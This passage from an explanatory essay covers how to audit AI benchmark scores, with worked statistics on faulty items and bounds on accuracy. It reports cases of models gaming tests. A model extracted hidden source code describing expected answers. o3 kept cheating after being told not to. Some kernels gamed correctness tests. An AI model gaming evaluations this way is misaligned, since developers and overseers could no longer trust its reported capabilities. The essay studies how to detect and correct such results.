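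Excluding whole tasks also discards any genuine improvements on them. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents* (2026) describes a narrower rule for 59 problems from Sakana AI's archive of about 30,000 kernels. For each problem, reviewers started with the fastest kernel the archive listed as correct. If it gamed the test or merely called existing library functions, they rejected it and moved to the next fastest. This rule usually keeps a result for each problem, but any exploit the reviewers miss is likely to be the result they keep, because they check the fastest kernels first.

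Physical limits provide a check that does not depend on the benchmark's own tests. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* gives the example of multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices on an Nvidia H100 chip. The calculation takes about 137 billion operations, and the chip can perform at most 990 trillion a second, so the calculation must take at least 0.138 milliseconds. A program that takes 0.30 milliseconds before optimisation therefore can't become more than about 2.2 times faster by running the same calculation more efficiently. The check catches only impossible speed-ups, so a false speed-up of 1.5 times would pass.

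A huge speed-up can be mathematically correct and still uninformative. One KernelBench task applied softmax, which rescales a list of numbers to add up to 1, and then took the mean. The answer is always the same for a list of a given length, so the fastest correct program ignores its input. METR's quality filters removed 43 KernelBench tasks for this and similar reasons. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab instead repaired tasks and replaced only those it considered unfixable. Repair takes more work, but it keeps that type of task in the benchmark.

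### One model, three ways to score its cheating

How cheating is scored can affect a result more than sampling error does. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The table shows the 50% time horizon under three ways of scoring the runs with cheating.

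| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The standard interval excludes both other estimates. The bootstrap redraws tasks and runs but applies the same scoring decision every time, so its interval can't reflect uncertainty about that decision. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

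Counting the cheating runs as failures measures what the model achieved legitimately, but may understate its ability, since it might have been able to solve those tasks without cheating. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding them is reasonable only if the model would have done about as well on those tasks as on others of the same length. Here, discarding them left METR with no data for several informative long tasks.

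Closing the loophole and rerunning the task would provide the missing evidence. Telling the model not to cheat may not be enough. In 2025, METR added such instructions to one task and ran o3 twenty times with each version of the prompt. The model still cheated in most runs.

### Surprising results that were real

Outside evidence can also support a surprising result, as it did for Claude Opus 4.6's high scores on RE-Bench, which seemed legitimate to METR. In METR's comparison, scores on a public task outside RE-Bench, which involves finding a formula that fits data, rose from 0% for Opus 4.5 to 83% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic also said it had not trained on the public tasks. That statement is weaker evidence than success on new private tasks would be, but together these observations make a fault less likely.

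Vendrow and colleagues found real model failures among the label errors. Developers had often treated scores of around 95% on older benchmarks as the practical maximum and blamed the remaining errors on bad questions. After the cleaning, most of the fifteen benchmarks still had no model with a perfect score. One question describes someone who stirs coffee with a pen, "because it got full of ink", and asks what "it" refers to. Most of the models tested in early 2025 answered incorrectly. Vendrow and colleagues also found whole types of question that models often got wrong. When asked which of two events came second, several models named the first over 85% of the time. If a model repeats the same kind of error across sound questions, that is good evidence of a weakness in the model.

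### The bias from checking only surprises

An audit limited to surprising results can make a score less accurate. Suppose a model truly solves 60 of 100 tasks, and the grader fails 5% of correct answers and passes 5% of incorrect ones. The grader then passes 59 answers, two of them incorrect, so the score is one point too low. An evaluator who reviews only the failures finds the three wrongly failed answers and raises the score to 62, which is two points too high. If nobody reviews the results of an equally good model, its score stays at 59 and it appears to be three points worse.

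OpenAI's audit covered only tasks that o3 often failed, so it was suited to finding tests that reject correct code. Tests that accept incorrect code are more likely to be among the 362 tasks outside the audit. This limitation matters little for OpenAI's decision to abandon the benchmark, but it means that the 82 faulty tasks are a minimum and do not show how scores would change after a full correction. Vendrow and colleagues also call their counts a lower bound, because they did not read questions on which every model agreed with the key. The same concern applies to the two Chatbot Arena votes that decided first place, since a review of other votes might have found just as many doubtful ones.

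Less selective checks can find different faults. Truong and colleagues inspected the first 100 GSM8K questions, as graded on the public leaderboard HELM, and judged about 30 invalid. Vendrow and colleagues had earlier removed or relabelled 9% of their GSM8K sample. The rates differ mainly because 28 of the 30 invalid questions had grading errors, which the earlier study did not count. On one question, the grader accepted $7 but rejected $7.00.

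Difficulty is also a poor guide to hidden faults. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit that uses language models to check multiple-choice questions, flagged 70% of the questions in the science benchmark ARC for possible leaks, shortcuts or at least two writing flaws. The flagged questions averaged −0.541 in difficulty on a standard statistical scale, and the others averaged −0.539. Questions with suspected leaks were easier than the rest, and questions with shortcuts or writing flaws were harder, so the differences cancelled out. Many of these flaws would not make a question invalid, but an evaluator looking only for unusually hard questions would miss the leaks.

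A random sample of ordinary items makes it possible to estimate what a targeted review misses. Suppose a benchmark has 500 items. The evaluator reviews the 100 most suspicious and finds 30 faults, then reviews a random 50 of the other 400 and finds two. The estimated total is

30 + 400 × 2/50 = 46 faults.

Reporting only the 30 known faults would understate the total, and applying the 30% rate to the whole benchmark would greatly overstate it, at 150. Two faults in fifty ordinary items give a Clopper-Pearson interval of 0.5% to 13.7% for the fault rate among such items, so the total could be from about 32 to 85. For SWE-bench Verified, if a random sample of 60 of the 362 tasks outside OpenAI's audit had contained no faults, the upper limit on faults among those 362 would have been about 5%, or 18 tasks.

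METR used a small version of this design to test a classifier that searches a model's private reasoning for cheating. OpenAI ran the classifier on past queries and gave METR the fifteen most suspicious cases and ten random ones from the rest. METR confirmed that the flagged cases contained reasoning about cheating, but didn't report how many of the random ten did. Even if none did, that would have been compatible with a rate of up to 26% among the rest.

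An audit can avoid much of the bias if the evaluator follows these steps:

1. Before seeing the scores, decide how to choose items for review, what evidence will count as a fault and what will happen to faulty items.
2. Mix the flagged items with a random sample of ordinary ones, including both passes and failures.
3. Hide the models' names and the scores, and have at least two reviewers judge each case independently.
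4. Apply every correction to all the models.
5. Publish the scores before and after the corrections, with the number of cases that remain unresolved.

The third step matters because a reviewer who knows that a correction would help a favoured model may accept weaker evidence for it. A reviewer who knows that a strong model failed every item in a batch may also expect to find faults. Hiding names does not always work, since a reviewer may recognise the model from its transcript. Reviewers sometimes need the score to judge an exploit, but they could record a first judgement before seeing it.

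### Bounds when some faults remain unresolved

Reviewers may disagree, or the evidence may no longer exist. The evaluator can then calculate the highest and lowest scores consistent with what is known. Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 items, and reviewers believe that up to four items are faulty but can't identify them. The evaluator would remove those items if they could. The score is lowest if all four are passes and highest if all four are failures:

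lowest score = 56/96 = 58.3%,

highest score = 60/96 = 62.5%.

Removing fewer than four items gives a score within this range. The range does not account for sampling error, so the next step is to calculate a Wilson interval for each extreme and keep the lowest and highest endpoints. This assumes that the items are independent.

| Case | Score | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| No items removed | 60.0% | 50.2% to 69.1% |
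| Four passes removed | 58.3% | 48.3% to 67.7% |
| Four failures removed | 62.5% | 52.5% to 71.5% |
| Combined | 58.3% to 62.5% | 48.3% to 71.5% |

The ordinary interval lies just above 50%, which would support a claim that the model can solve most items of this kind. The combined interval does not support that claim. Whichever items are faulty, the combined interval contains the one that the evaluator would have calculated after finding them, so its coverage is at least as high.

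If the suspected fault is a wrong score rather than a bad item, all 100 items stay and up to four results change. The score could then be from 56% to 64%, and the combined interval is 46.2% to 72.7%. When comparing two models, the evaluator has to remove the same items from both, and the worst case for the leading model is that the four items removed are ones only it passed.

Adding items reduces sampling error, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty about faults if the suspected share stays the same. With 6,000 passes on 10,000 items and up to 400 suspected faults, the possible scores still run from 58.3% to 62.5%. Including sampling error widens this interval to 57.3% to 63.5%. Most of the width comes from the unresolved items, so reviewing more of them would narrow the interval more than adding new items would.

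When scores have no upper limit, doubt about whether one score is real can matter more than sampling error. If nobody can establish whether the speed-up of 21 is real, an interval that allows for both possibilities must cover the t-interval for the nineteen ordinary programs and the BCa interval for all twenty, so it runs from 0.9 to 6.0.
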